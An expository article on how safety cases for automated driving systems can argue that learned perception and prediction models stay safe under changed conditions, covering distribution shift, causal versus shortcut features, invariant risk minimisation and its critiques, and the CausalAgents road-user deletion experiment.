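# Evidence that automated driving systems stay safe when sensors, weather and roads change

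## What a safety case says about changed conditions, and what a causal feature is

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated limits, without human supervision. Developers train and test an ADS on certain roads, in certain weather and with certain sensors, but conditions change after it is deployed. Leaves fall, a city puts up new signs, electric scooters arrive, or a supplier discontinues a camera. Before deployment, the developer has to argue in a document called a safety case that the vehicle will drive safely despite such changes. A public authority, a technical service or another independent body then assesses the safety case. The UN regulation of June 2026 on driverless systems takes this approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*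 (2026).

No test programme covers every condition, so the developer needs a reason to think that results from tested conditions hold in untested ones. One proposed reason is that the system relies on causal features. Much of an ADS consists of models trained on data. Such a model may rely on features tied to what matters on the road, such as a person's outline and motion, or on features that merely accompanied it in the data, such as the painted stripes on which people usually stood. Outline and motion should still work where there are no stripes. If the developer could show that the model uses only the first kind of feature, that would be a reason to expect test results to hold in new conditions. The strength of that reason depends on where the models sit in the system, what a safety case consists of, and what "causal" means.

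### From sensor data to a driving decision

Cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance with laser light) produce data many times a second. Perception software uses the data to estimate the position and class of things around the vehicle, such as lanes, cars and people. Prediction software estimates where the other road users will move next. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and control software works the steering and brakes. For example, if a woman is walking towards the kerb, perception detects a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, prediction gives a high chance that she will step into the lane within two seconds, and the planner slows the car.

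An error early in this chain does not always lead to danger. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, trace the path from error to danger using the vocabulary of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a system performs inadequately without having a fault. In their example, a vehicle meets an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop. The network's training data held no similar signs, so the network misclassifies it, and the vehicle may fail to stop. But if the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also orders a stop, the error does no harm. A safety case therefore needs a separate step to get from a detector's error rate to a vehicle's crash rate.

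End-to-end models merge the steps into one network, which developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or a driving command. *Argus* (2025) tests a framework for keeping an ADS out of hazards on three end-to-end systems and one modular system, Apollo. In a modular system, an assessor can inspect the list of detected pedestrians and set a limit on how many may be missing. Some end-to-end models also produce such a list along the way, but a cue in the image can still influence the steering without appearing in the list.

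### The parts of a safety case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems with learned components, under contract to the British defence laboratory Dstl. They work with claims (assertions about the system), evidence (facts that serve as the basis for a claim) and arguments (the reasoning that links the two). A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any evidence to support directly, so the developer breaks it into sub-claims until each one is concrete enough to test. A side claim justifies each such step. A small invented case has these parts:

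- Top claim: the ADS is acceptably safe on the streets of one city, by day and by night, at up to 50 km/h.
- Sub-claim: perception detects 99.8% of pedestrians near the vehicle's path early enough for it to brake.
- Argument: the top claim splits into one sub-claim per hazard, and an undetected pedestrian is one of the hazards. The side claim is that the list of hazards is complete.
- Evidence: detection results on a large set of labelled images from that city.
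- Defeater: the team recorded the images between April and September, so the results may not hold for people in winter coats.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. If the developer's January logs had shown that the detector missed one pedestrian in twenty, that would be a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the sub-claim is false. The absence of winter images is an undercutting defeater, because the sub-claim may well be true but the evidence no longer gives much reason to believe it. Changed conditions mostly enter a safety case as undercutting defeaters.

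Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, put the weak step into symbols. Let A stand for the assumptions about the inputs (the pedestrian may be partly hidden, say) and G for the guarantee (the model finds her). The safety case has to establish that

P(G holds | A holds) > c

over all inputs that satisfy A, where c is the required level of performance. What the developer has is a score on a finite sample S that exceeds some target. Getting from the score to the inequality takes further claims: that S can expose the faults that matter, that S represents the whole input domain, that the score correlates with performance in use, and that the result extends to the whole domain even where nobody knows yet what might cause a failure.

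In their own experiment, they trained SqueezeNet, a small image network, on CityPersons, a collection of street scenes with labelled pedestrians, and looked for internal feature maps (grids of activations that respond to particular patterns) tied to the lower half of the body. Then they masked that half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. Ten such maps had activation rates of 80% to 86% with the legs visible and 5% to 25% with the legs masked. The experiment measured the maps, not the final detections, so it does not establish that the network misses people whose legs are hidden. But it gives an assessor a reason to ask about pedestrians behind parked cars, which a good average score over the test images would not have done.

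### The operational design domain

The assumptions in a driving safety case begin with the operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of roads, weather, light, speeds and traffic for which the developer designs the system. The commonly used definition comes from standard J3016, published by the engineers' association SAE International. It includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

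People write an ODD in words, which describe conditions only coarsely. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the distribution of conditions in the ODD (how often it rains, how many cyclists there are) from the distribution of sensor data (which pixels and laser returns reach the network). An entry such as "urban road, daylight, light rain" fits a practically unlimited number of images, so conditions can change a great deal without crossing any limit the developer wrote down.

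When a vehicle designed for motorways turns onto a mountain road, it leaves its ODD. The claim about pedestrians or lanes no longer applies, and the safety case has to rest on another claim, that the system detects the exit and brings the vehicle to a safe state. A map or a rain sensor can often detect such an exit. A shift inside the ODD is harder to handle. When winter coats appear on the streets of the invented city, the vehicle is still where its developer promised it would drive safely. The claim still applies, but the evidence for it has become less relevant. The vehicle has passed no stated limit, so a check against the ODD will not stop it.

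### Four kinds of change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The term covers changes that require quite different evidence. Here, X is the model's input and Y is the quantity it estimates, such as whether a pedestrian is present or where she will be in two seconds.

The mildest change is a different mix of known conditions. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 1% by night. If a tenth of the encounters happen in the dark, it misses 0.19% overall. If winter raises that share to a half, it misses 0.55%, which breaks the sub-claim above. The existing tests are enough to calculate this, because they covered both day and night. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, use the established terms covariate shift, when P(X) changes but P(Y | X)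 does not, and prior probability shift, when P(Y) changes, as when a street has more cyclists than before. They caution that even under covariate shift a model may need adapting to the new mix, because a model trained on limited data fits best where those data were dense.

Known objects can also look unfamiliar, such as a delivery van in new colours or a pedestrian in a carnival costume, but the right response stays the same. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) isolates this kind of change in simulation by keeping the hazard and road the same and altering only the appearance and arrangement of the objects. With this design, a policy should cope if it has learned to drive but do worse if it has memorised familiar scenes.

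When a developer replaces a camera, or moves it from the roof to the windscreen, the same pedestrian on the same street produces different pixels. Abrecht and colleagues also count different image processing as this kind of change, along with synthetic training images that do not resemble real ones. They also note that sensors drift as they age.

The last kind of change is in the relation between cues and behaviour. A pedestrian who stops at the kerb and looks at an oncoming car usually waits in one city but usually walks in another, where drivers give way. A system can perceive her perfectly in both cities and still predict wrongly in one, because P(Y | X), the probability of her behaviour given the cues, has changed. Schölkopf and colleagues use the term "concept drift" for a change in the function that links cause and effect.

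One event can combine several of these. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a detector whose training data contain no electric scooters will generally label the rider a pedestrian. That error is a matter of appearance, but a prediction model that then applies walking pace will place the rider several metres short of where she ends up, because the relation between "pedestrian" and speed has failed too.

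### Causal features and shortcuts

A model can find an object reliably and still fail when the object's appearance changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes many such failures to shortcuts, which are decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A network that seems to recognise cows fails when the cow stands on a beach, because it relied heavily on the grass. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

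Their toy example shows why ordinary testing does not catch this. A network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. If the test pictures follow the same pattern, all three rules score the same, so no number of such pictures can show which one the network learned. When the experimenters put the objects elsewhere, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned position. Driving data can also let a model learn the wrong rule. In nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, straight driving heavily outnumbers turning, and *CausalVAD* (2026) warns that models can learn from it that going straight is the default.

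A shortcut feature, also called a spurious feature, predicts well in the training data through a correlation that may not hold elsewhere. A causal feature is related to the quantity being estimated because of how the scene works, so the relation should hold across conditions. For example, a cyclist's speed and heading are causal features because they determine where she will be a second from now. The bus shelter behind her doesn't determine her position, but it could be a shortcut feature if cyclists in the recordings often slowed down near bus shelters.

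The direction of causation complicates that definition. In prediction, the features cause Y, as when present speed leads to future position. In perception, Y causes the features, because the pedestrian causes the pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues call this second case anticausal prediction and show that the stable mechanism is P(X | Y), how pedestrians produce images, whereas P(Y | X) changes whenever pedestrians become more or less common. Suppose a certain upright outline appears for 90% of pedestrians and 5% of other objects. If half of the candidate objects are pedestrians, an object with that outline is a pedestrian 95% of the time. If only one in twenty is a pedestrian, the figure falls to 49%, even though pedestrians look the same as before.

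*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) includes a reply to this. In its closing dialogue, one of two characters objects that image classifiers learn to reproduce the labels of human annotators, who chose them by looking at the image. On that view the pixels X do cause the label Y, and P(Y | X) should be nearly constant. The objection helps explain good benchmark results, but it settles less about safety, because the car must avoid the pedestrian, not the label. For perception, "causal feature" has to mean something like a stable effect of the object itself, such as body outline or gait, rather than a trace of its usual surroundings.

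### The invariance condition

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a condition that one can test. Let e index the environments in which somebody has collected data. A set of features satisfies invariance if

P(Y | features) is the same in every environment e.

The distribution of the features may differ considerably between environments, and only the relation from features to outcome has to stay the same. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear causal systems, the complete set of direct causes of the outcome Y meets this condition as long as the change of environment does not act directly on Y.

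In a three-variable example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with random noise added at each step. The environments differ in σ², the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in every environment. For X₂ alone it is σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 when σ² is 10 and 0.976 when σ² is 20. A predictor that uses both variables puts most of its weight on X₂, because X₂ tracks Y more closely than X₁ does. This predictor is the most accurate of the three in each of these environments, but its error can grow without limit in an environment where something else sets X₂, for example to a million.

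We can expect a model's relation to the outcome to stay the same across conditions only if the model includes the complete set of direct causes. Let Y be whether a pedestrian steps off the kerb in the next two seconds, and suppose that Y depends on the gap to the nearest car and on the pedestrian signal. If a model uses the gap and ignores the signal, the relation between the gap and Y will differ between crossings with signals and crossings without, even though the gap is a real cause. *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference* (2018) starts from the problem that invariance cannot be expected to hold when some direct causes are unobserved. Pedestrian behaviour has this problem because a pedestrian's hurry is also a direct cause, and no camera measures it.

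In driving, the test designer largely decides what counts as an environment. It can be a city, a season, a type of weather, a sensor set or a simulator. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trains in one simulated town and tests in four others, where the three compared methods completed on average between 5.8% and 14.3% of their tasks. *CURVE* (2026), a study of collision-risk assessment, trains on one simulated data set and tests on another and on real footage. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) stresses that an environment in this sense is an index the experimenter picks, not a random draw. A developer whose model passed in nineteen of twenty cities therefore cannot infer a 95% chance of success in the next city unless she drew the cities at random from the places where the vehicles will run.

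The choice also determines how much passing the test shows. Two random halves of one data set follow the same distribution, so almost any feature will look invariant across them, including the position of the stars and moons. Splitting the data by some arbitrary variable creates differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can introduce new spurious correlations. Invariance alone is also not enough, because a model that uses no features and always gives the same answer can satisfy the condition. *DivIL* (2025) therefore also requires invariant features to carry as much information about Y as the full input does.

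### The argument from causal features to safety

The causal approach has a strong theoretical starting point. Suppose one structural causal model (a set of equations that produce each variable from its causes and some noise) underlies all environments, and changes of environment leave the equation for Y essentially unchanged. Then, as Arjovsky and colleagues state, a predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error across all environments if and only if it uses only the direct causes of Y. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a theorem to the same effect and adds that, without some structural assumption about how the data arise, no algorithm can generalise uniformly over all possible changes. An argument from tested to untested conditions therefore needs an assumption from outside the test data, and causal structure is a candidate.

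Applied to the sub-claim on pedestrians, or to a claim about prediction, the argument runs as follows.

Premise 1: In the tested conditions, the model estimates Y accurately enough for the driving task.

Premise 2: The model's output depends on causal features and on nothing else.

Premise 3: In the new conditions, the sensors and the network still recover those features from the raw data.

Premise 4: P(Y | features) is the same in the new conditions as in the tested ones.

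Premise 5: The feature values that occur in the new conditions lie within the range that the tests covered.

Conclusion: For any given feature values, the model is as accurate in the new conditions as it was in the tests.

The conclusion holds only for given feature values, so the overall error rate can still change when all five premises are true. If running children make up a larger share of the pedestrians near a new route, and the model is worse at predicting them, its overall error rises. The developer can correct for this if she knows the new proportions, by weighting the old results with them as in the day-and-night example.

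In a safety case, the argument would serve as a side claim connecting the test results to a claim about untested conditions, and a doubt about any premise would be an undercutting defeater. An assessor would look for different evidence on each premise. Premise 2 is about how the model works internally, and accuracy on familiar data cannot establish it, as the stars and moons example shows. A developer might instead offer experiments that alter the irrelevant parts of a scene, or a training method meant to favour features that hold across environments. A new camera, or fog in front of the old one, bears on premise 3. The pedestrian's outline and gait have not changed, but the assessor needs to know how much of them reaches the network. Premise 4 is more about people and traffic than about software, so the assessor would check whether pedestrians and drivers in the new place respond to the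 same cues in the same way, and whether some cause that the model leaves out, such as the crossing signal, differs there. For premise 5, the assessor needs a record of the speeds, distances and degrees of occlusion in the tests, to compare with what the vehicle will meet.

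## Invariant risk minimisation: training on features that hold across conditions

Accuracy on familiar data cannot establish that a model ignores shortcuts, but a developer can try to train it to ignore them. The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019. The developer groups the training data by recording conditions, and the method penalises the model if the relation between its output and the outcome varies across those conditions. If IRM worked reliably, it would support the premise that the model's output depends only on causal features.

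### The training objective

Ordinary training pools all the data and adjusts the model to minimise its average error. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), where "risk" means expected error. The model can use any cue that lowers the average, whether or not the cue is stable. Developers usually also shuffle the pool, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this destroys information about how each correlation changed between data sources.

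IRM keeps the sources apart. In its ideal form, it looks for internal features such that one and the same classifier, placed on top of them, is the best possible classifier in every environment. Checking this directly would mean solving a second optimisation problem inside the first, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1. Training then minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

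Here Φ is the whole model, which outputs a score, and Rᵉ(Φ) is its average error in environment e. The number w is a "dummy" classifier that multiplies the score, but it is fixed at 1, so it never changes the output. The slope of the error with respect to w shows whether scaling all the scores in environment e slightly up or down would reduce the error there. If it would, the slope is not zero and the penalty grows. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

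The penalty is therefore low when a model's scores have the right strength in each environment. Scores based on an unstable cue raise the penalty because they are too weak where the cue predicts well and too strong where it predicts poorly.

### A shape cue and a brightness cue

Suppose a detector has to decide whether a pedestrian is ahead, and there is one in half of the cases. It uses two cues, whose errors are independent. A shape cue is right 80% of the time in every condition. A cue from the brightness of the road is right 95% of the time by day and 30% at night. Combining the cues doesn't reduce daytime errors, because when they disagree by day, brightness is more likely to be right. Training on daytime data therefore produces a detector that follows brightness, and its error rate rises from 5% by day to 70% at night.

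Even ordinary training can correct this if the pool includes enough night data. When a tenth of the pool comes from the night, brightness is right in 88.5% of the pool and is still the better cue. Shape becomes the better cue once the night share passes 23%. With equal shares of day and night, brightness is right only 62.5% of the time and the detector's decisions follow shape, but its confidence still depends on brightness. It gives a pedestrian a probability of 87% when both cues indicate one and 71% when only shape does. The true probabilities at night are 63% and 90%.

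IRM helps more when the shortcut works well in every training condition. Suppose the developer has data from noon, when brightness is right 95% of the time, and from dusk, when it is right 85% of the time. Pooling them gives 90%, so ordinary training still favours brightness, and the detector fails at night. If a pedestrian is labelled +1 and no pedestrian −1, and error is squared, the best score from shape alone is 0.6 times the cue at both noon and dusk. The best score from brightness alone is 0.9 times the cue at noon and 0.7 times at dusk, so no single multiple suits both except zero, which ignores brightness. At the compromise of 0.8, the brightness score has a total error of 0.72 over the two environments and a penalty of 0.0512 times λ. The shape score has a total error of 1.28 and no penalty, so its sum of error and penalty is lower once λ exceeds about 11.

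A detector that follows shape will be right 80% of the time at night, even though it had no night data. But its accuracy drops from 90% to 80% in the conditions the developer does have data for.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images with the same structure. They trained small networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time. Then they coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

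Over ten runs, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in testing. An ordinary network given only greyscale images reached 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM removed most of the dependence on colour, even though its training did not identify colour as the feature to ignore.

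The result is weaker than it looks because Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRM network partly by its test accuracy. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that they tried random settings and kept the network with the best worst-case accuracy over the training and test environments, but set the ordinary networks' parameters arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues reran the problem over many random settings, IRM still had clearly lower test error than ordinary training. But if they had chosen the network by its results on the training environments, it would have done notably worse in the test than a constant output of zero.

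*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) also reran Coloured MNIST, holding out each of the three environments in turn. With settings chosen on data from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy and ordinary training 52.0%. With settings chosen on data from the test environment, the figures were 70.2% and 58.5%. IRM's advantage therefore depended on data from the test environment, which developers don't have for conditions they haven't encountered.

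Better coverage of conditions in training helped even without such information. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a training environment in which the colour correlation was reversed. The baseline methods, which had failed in the reversed test environment, then came much closer to their typical accuracy there. In driving, this corresponds to adding night data to the noon and dusk recordings.

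### How many conditions the method needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when the ideal form of IRM succeeds. In its model, each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with dₑ environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. In the linear case, IRM needs more than dₑ training environments to find the best predictor that relies on invariant features alone. With dₑ or fewer, some predictors that use environmental features also satisfy the invariance constraint and have lower training error.

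This happens because shortcuts can cancel each other's variation. Suppose there are two shortcuts with equal noise. When a pedestrian is present, the first rises by 3 units at noon and 1 at dusk, and the second by 1 at noon and 3 at dusk. Their sum rises by 4 both times, so a model that uses the sum meets the constraint, even though both shortcuts might fall when a pedestrian is present at night. Adding a third condition would normally reveal that the sum varies, but if fifty aspects of a street scene relate to pedestrians in ways that can change, the developer needs at least 51 distinct conditions. Recording more hours at noon and dusk would not help, because Rosenfeld and colleagues already assume unlimited data from each condition.

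The original theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues also required more environments as the size of the representation grew. They called this requirement pessimistic, since two or three environments had been enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues give this view some support by proving that any two distinct environments are enough for the ideal form of IRM in a two-cue problem like the one above. They prove something similar for conditions that vary with an underlying parameter in a very regular way (in mathematical terms, analytically). If the variation is only continuous, even infinitely many training conditions from one part of the range may give no information about the rest. Fading daylight may be regular enough, but the relation between brightness and pedestrians can change abruptly when street lamps and headlights come on.

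The results are worse for neural networks, which are not linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training conditions and all features everywhere else. It is identical to the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data, and its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. In a sufficiently different condition, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and if the shortcut reverses there, nearly all its answers can be wrong. They do not prove that training will find such a predictor, but its existence means that a near-zero penalty is not enough to show, in a safety case, that a model ignores shortcuts. The exception is when the training conditions roughly cover the conditions of use, but they expect ordinary training to do as well there.

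IRMv1 also checks invariance more loosely than ideal IRM, because it tests only a single multiplier. Kamath and colleagues show this with a stable cue that is right 90% of the time and a shortcut that is right 80% and 75% of the time in two training environments. In the limit of very large λ, the IRMv1 solution depends more on the shortcut than the ordinary solution does. When the shortcut's accuracy falls to 10%, the error (half the mean squared error) is 0.18 for ideal IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for IRMv1. Adding any number of training environments does not change these results if the shortcut is right more than 72% of the time in each. With real networks on coloured digits, IRMv1 and ordinary training performed about equally, so the practical damage was smaller than the theory predicts.

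A very strict penalty also makes the result sensitive to small changes in the data. In another of their examples, Kamath and colleagues shifted the cues' error rates by half a percentage point or less, as sampling noise would, and the strict version switched from the right predictor to one that always outputs zero. Developers avoid this with a moderate λ, but nobody has a principled way to choose its value.

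### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

IRM is part of a wider field, domain generalisation, in which researchers train on data from several conditions and test on one held out of training. By 2020 the field had dozens of algorithms with published gains, but each group used its own data, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, and ran nine algorithms on seven image data sets under three rules for choosing settings. They drew twenty random settings for each algorithm and held-out condition and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

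Under the rule that used data from the training conditions, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on held-out conditions, IRM 66.0% and the best algorithm 67.2%. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of ordinary training to larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, for instance their colour or crop. They describe augmentation as a way to remove features. In the pedestrian example, a developer who suspects the brightness cue could randomise the road's brightness in her training images until the cue carried no information. This works only for shortcuts someone has thought of, whereas IRM was meant to find unknown ones.

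None of the seven data sets contained driving scenes, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested self-driving cars in different cities as a more realistic test.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The finding has held up on the DomainBed tasks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the success of pooled training a "persistent puzzle" and cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a better-tuned version of pooled training, outperformed all recent methods. The paper's theory favours giving the model information about the current condition, which is nearly the opposite of invariance. In the pedestrian example, a detector with the time of day as an input could rely on brightness by day and shape at night. It would be right 95% of the time by day and 80% at night, while the invariant detector would be right 80% of the time in both. But the detector with the time input would need data from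 both conditions and a reliable way to tell them apart on the road.

Results are more mixed for models that combine several kinds of input. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks such as recognising actions from video and sound. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training, but some of the gains they report are larger. In diagnosing motor faults, the best method scored 78.2%, against 69.9% for ordinary training. In recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, the best method scored 64.9%, against 59.8%. However, the method that did best on the kitchen videos did worst on the motors, behind ordinary training, so a developer could not have known in advance which method to pick. The study did not test IRM or use driving data.

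Driving perception has changed more, because developers can now start from large models that others have pretrained on huge image collections. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews over forty methods for segmentation, the task of assigning each pixel to a class such as road or person. Most of the older methods are designed to extract features that generalise from the training set. One compares a network's features for an image and an altered copy, then trains the network to rely less on the features that change most. The newer methods are mainly designed to preserve what the pretrained model has already learned while adapting it to the task.

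*Leveraging Depth and Language for Open-Vocabulary Domain-Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares ways of adapting one large pretrained model, DINOv2, with images from the video game GTA5. The experimenters tested each version on three collections of real street scenes and scored it by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. Training all the parameters gave 61.7%. Training only the final stage and leaving the pretrained part unchanged gave 61.1%, which suggests that DINOv2 had most of its ability to handle real streets before the adaptation. Three methods that add a small number of trainable parameters gave 64.3%, 66.1% and 67.7%. The highest score belongs to the experimenters' own method, so it needs independent confirmation, but *Rein++* (2025) also reports gains over other ways of fine-tuning, across five pretrained models.

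Ordinary training is therefore no longer the best choice in this setting. But the improvement doesn't show that IRM works, because these methods protect pretrained features instead of penalising variation between conditions. It may also not be generalisation to new conditions in the strict sense. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed for leaving the use of pretrained weights out of its definition, because information about the "unseen" condition may leak in through them. Web images probably include many streets at night and in the rain. Pretraining on them may make a model a better detector, but a test on rainy streets then measures how it handles a condition that was in its training data.

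### Use in a safety case

If a safety case states that the developer trained the pedestrian detector with IRM, an assessor can conclude that the developer tried to suppress shortcuts but learns very little about whether this worked. The results of Rosenfeld and Kamath show that a low penalty on the training data adds little more evidence.

The assessor would first want the list of training conditions. If it contains only noon, overcast and dusk, the method gives no reason to trust the detector at night. She would also ask how the developer chose λ and the final network. If the developer used results from night drives to choose them, night is no longer an unseen condition, and the night results overstate how well the detector would do in a new condition.

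The most useful evidence would be a comparison between the invariant detector and the same network after ordinary training, with equal effort spent on tuning each. The test conditions would be ones that the developer kept out of training, tuning and, as far as possible, pretraining. Missing fewer pedestrians in those conditions would be evidence for the detector, whatever the training method. The comparison also has to include familiar conditions, because a detector that stops using a shortcut may lose accuracy where the shortcut worked. If the safety case includes a claim that the system detects 99.8% of pedestrians by day, the invariant version has to meet that figure too.

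Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that no one can test the assumed invariance in advance. An assessor could therefore reasonably accept IRM as a design measure but leave the defeater about winter coats open until the developer has results from winter.

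## Motion prediction when irrelevant road users are removed or traffic changes

Prediction models allow a more direct test for shortcuts than image models do. A typical prediction model receives a map and a list of the surrounding road users with their recent positions and speeds. An experimenter can delete only one road user from the list. If that road user influenced nobody, the prediction should stay the same. If it changes anyway, the model was probably using that road user as a cue, which contradicts premise 2 of the causal argument, that the output depends only on causal features.

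### The CausalAgents experiment

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo ran this test in *Causal Agents* (2022), using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic scenes. The models had to predict the recording vehicle's own path up to 8 seconds ahead, because each scene was recorded only from that vehicle's viewpoint.

Five annotators watched each 20-second recording and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. They were instructed to include anyone they were unsure about. Roelofs and colleagues counted a road user as relevant if even one annotator had marked it, and only one annotator had marked 24% of the relevant road users. Even with this generous rule, only 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant on average. The relevant road users were on average 28 metres from the vehicle, compared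 with 49 metres for all road users.

The experimenters deleted all the irrelevant road users and ran the models again. They tested six versions of three models that were among the best at the time: MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer. For comparison, they also ran the models after deleting only the relevant road users, and after deleting a random selection of irrelevant ones equal in number to the relevant ones.

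### The error measure

A driver approaching a junction may do several things, so the models output six possible paths for each scene. The usual error measure, minADE (minimum average displacement error), takes the average distance between predicted and actual positions along each path and keeps the smallest:

minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖predicted position on path k at time t − actual position at time t‖

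Suppose a car drives straight on, and a model predicts two possible paths for it. At three successive moments, the straight path is off by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 metres, an average of 0.3 metres. The other path turns right and is off by 1, 3 and 8 metres, an average of 4 metres. The minADE is the lower of the two averages, 0.3 metres. It would be the same if the model had rated the right turn as far more likely, because minADE ignores the probabilities the model assigns to its paths. A planner that acts on the most likely path could therefore perform badly with a model that has a good minADE.

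### What the 25 to 38% means

The abstract of *Causal Agents* reports a "25-38% relative change in minADE" after the irrelevant road users were deleted. This figure measures how much the prediction error changed in either direction, rather than a net increase. Roelofs and colleagues averaged the absolute change in each scene over all scenes and divided by the original error, because gains and losses partly cancelled out in the ordinary average. With MultiPath++, the predictions improved in 43% of the scenes.

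For example, if the error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 metres in one scene and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 metres in another, the average error is 0.4 metres both before and after. But the average size of the change is 0.2 metres, so this measure gives 50%.

For MultiPath++, the average error rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, or 5%, while the average size of the change, whether up or down, was 0.141 metres, or 37.5%. Across all six versions, the average error rose by 2% to 8%. The average size of the change, 25% to 38%, is a fair measure of how unstable the predictions were but a poor guide to how much worse they became.

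For a safety case, the extreme scenes matter more than either average. The error changed by 0.1 metres or less in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few, and by up to 8 metres in some. In one scene, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road once the irrelevant road users were gone. In another, a version trained for too long predicted that the vehicle would slow down, although the road had become emptier.

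Relevant road users affected the models' predictions more than irrelevant ones did. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, compared with 0.131 metres for deleting all the irrelevant ones, who were far more numerous. When the experimenters deleted only as many irrelevant road users as relevant ones, the error changed by 0.051 metres.

### Whether a changed prediction is a fault

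Some of the changes may have been correct, because the labels can be wrong. Roelofs and colleagues expected annotators to mark only the road users that directly influenced the vehicle. If the vehicle was following a queue of five cars, that meant only the car directly in front, even though braking by the first car in the queue could eventually slow the vehicle too.

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) also object, in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, that the annotators judged road users one at a time but the experimenters deleted them together. If two pedestrians block the vehicle's path, removing only one changes nothing, but removing both lets the vehicle go. They simulated crowds of pedestrians, which let them rerun a scene without some of the people and observe the effect. The pedestrian they were following often changed course when more than two supposedly irrelevant neighbours were removed.

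The deletions also produce unusual scenes. A city street without parked cars or distant traffic may be rare in the training data, so a model could fail there because the input is unfamiliar. That would violate premise 5, that the feature values lie within the tested range. Roelofs and colleagues find this explanation plausible, since the models became less stable as more road users were removed. But some predictions also ignored the road layout after the deletions, which suggests that the models had learned a shortcut in the strict sense, using other vehicles instead of the map to infer where one can drive.

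Even if the models do rely on a shortcut, this may not be dangerous. The experiment tested them without a planner, and it measured predictions of the recording vehicle's own path, which the planner decides in a deployed system. As with detection errors, showing that changed predictions lead to crashes would require separate evidence.

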